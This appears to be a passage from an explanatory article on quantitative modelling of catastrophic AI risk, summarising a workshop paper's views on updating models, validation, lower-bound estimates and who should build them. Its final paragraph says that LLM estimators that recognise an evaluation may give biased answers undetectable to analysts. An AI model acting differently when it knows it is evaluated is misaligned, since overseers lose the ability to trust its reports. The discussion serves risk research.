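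*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that its experts could not agree on how often to update a model, but generally thought that new evidence should trigger updates, rather than only a fixed schedule. Possible triggers include a much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack or the failure of an important assumption. The paper recommends recording the evidence and confidence behind each parameter, so that someone can tell which parameters an incident affects. Near misses would provide more evidence, and Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents* reports that Britain plans to examine how to identify and report them. It may still be hard to establish what AI contributed, because databases of software flaws typically don't record it.

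### What practitioners have not solved

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* came out of a workshop of 22 experts, and its contributors include people who developed two of the main quantitative approaches. The paper offers no satisfactory way to validate a model of catastrophic AI risk without past catastrophes to test it against. It suggests checking how much the result changes when an input changes, and testing individual parts of the model. For example, trials comparing novices with and without AI could help estimate the chance of an attack, but it is much harder to imagine a trial of how a government would behave after 10,000 deaths.

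Models also leave out some scenarios, so the participants thought many current estimates may be lower bounds. If so, the 9.7% in this example would not prove that the risk is below 10%, even if all seven answers were right. Adding scenarios and detail would require more parameters, and the participants doubted that the available data could support them.

They favour using several models with different assumptions and looking for conclusions that hold across them. The two maps above show how this could work. On the original map, preventing either the race or the attack leaves a 4% chance of at least one catastrophe. If attacks cause races, preventing the race leaves 7.9% and preventing the attack leaves 3.9%. Preventing attacks is worthwhile on both maps, but how much to spend on slowing the race depends on which map is right, so evidence about the direction of the arrow between race and attack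 would be especially valuable.

It is also unclear who should do this work. Workshop participants thought AI developers might have to produce at least the basic models, with outside evaluators able to challenge them. They also thought no organisation should both advise a developer and audit it. They wanted general findings to circulate more widely than detailed scenarios, which could help an attacker.

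Using LLM estimators would reduce the cost, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that, for questions such as the chance of a loss of control, the estimators have the same basic design as the systems under assessment. As the estimators become more capable and better at recognising an evaluation, their answers may become biased in ways that an analyst without outside data could not detect.
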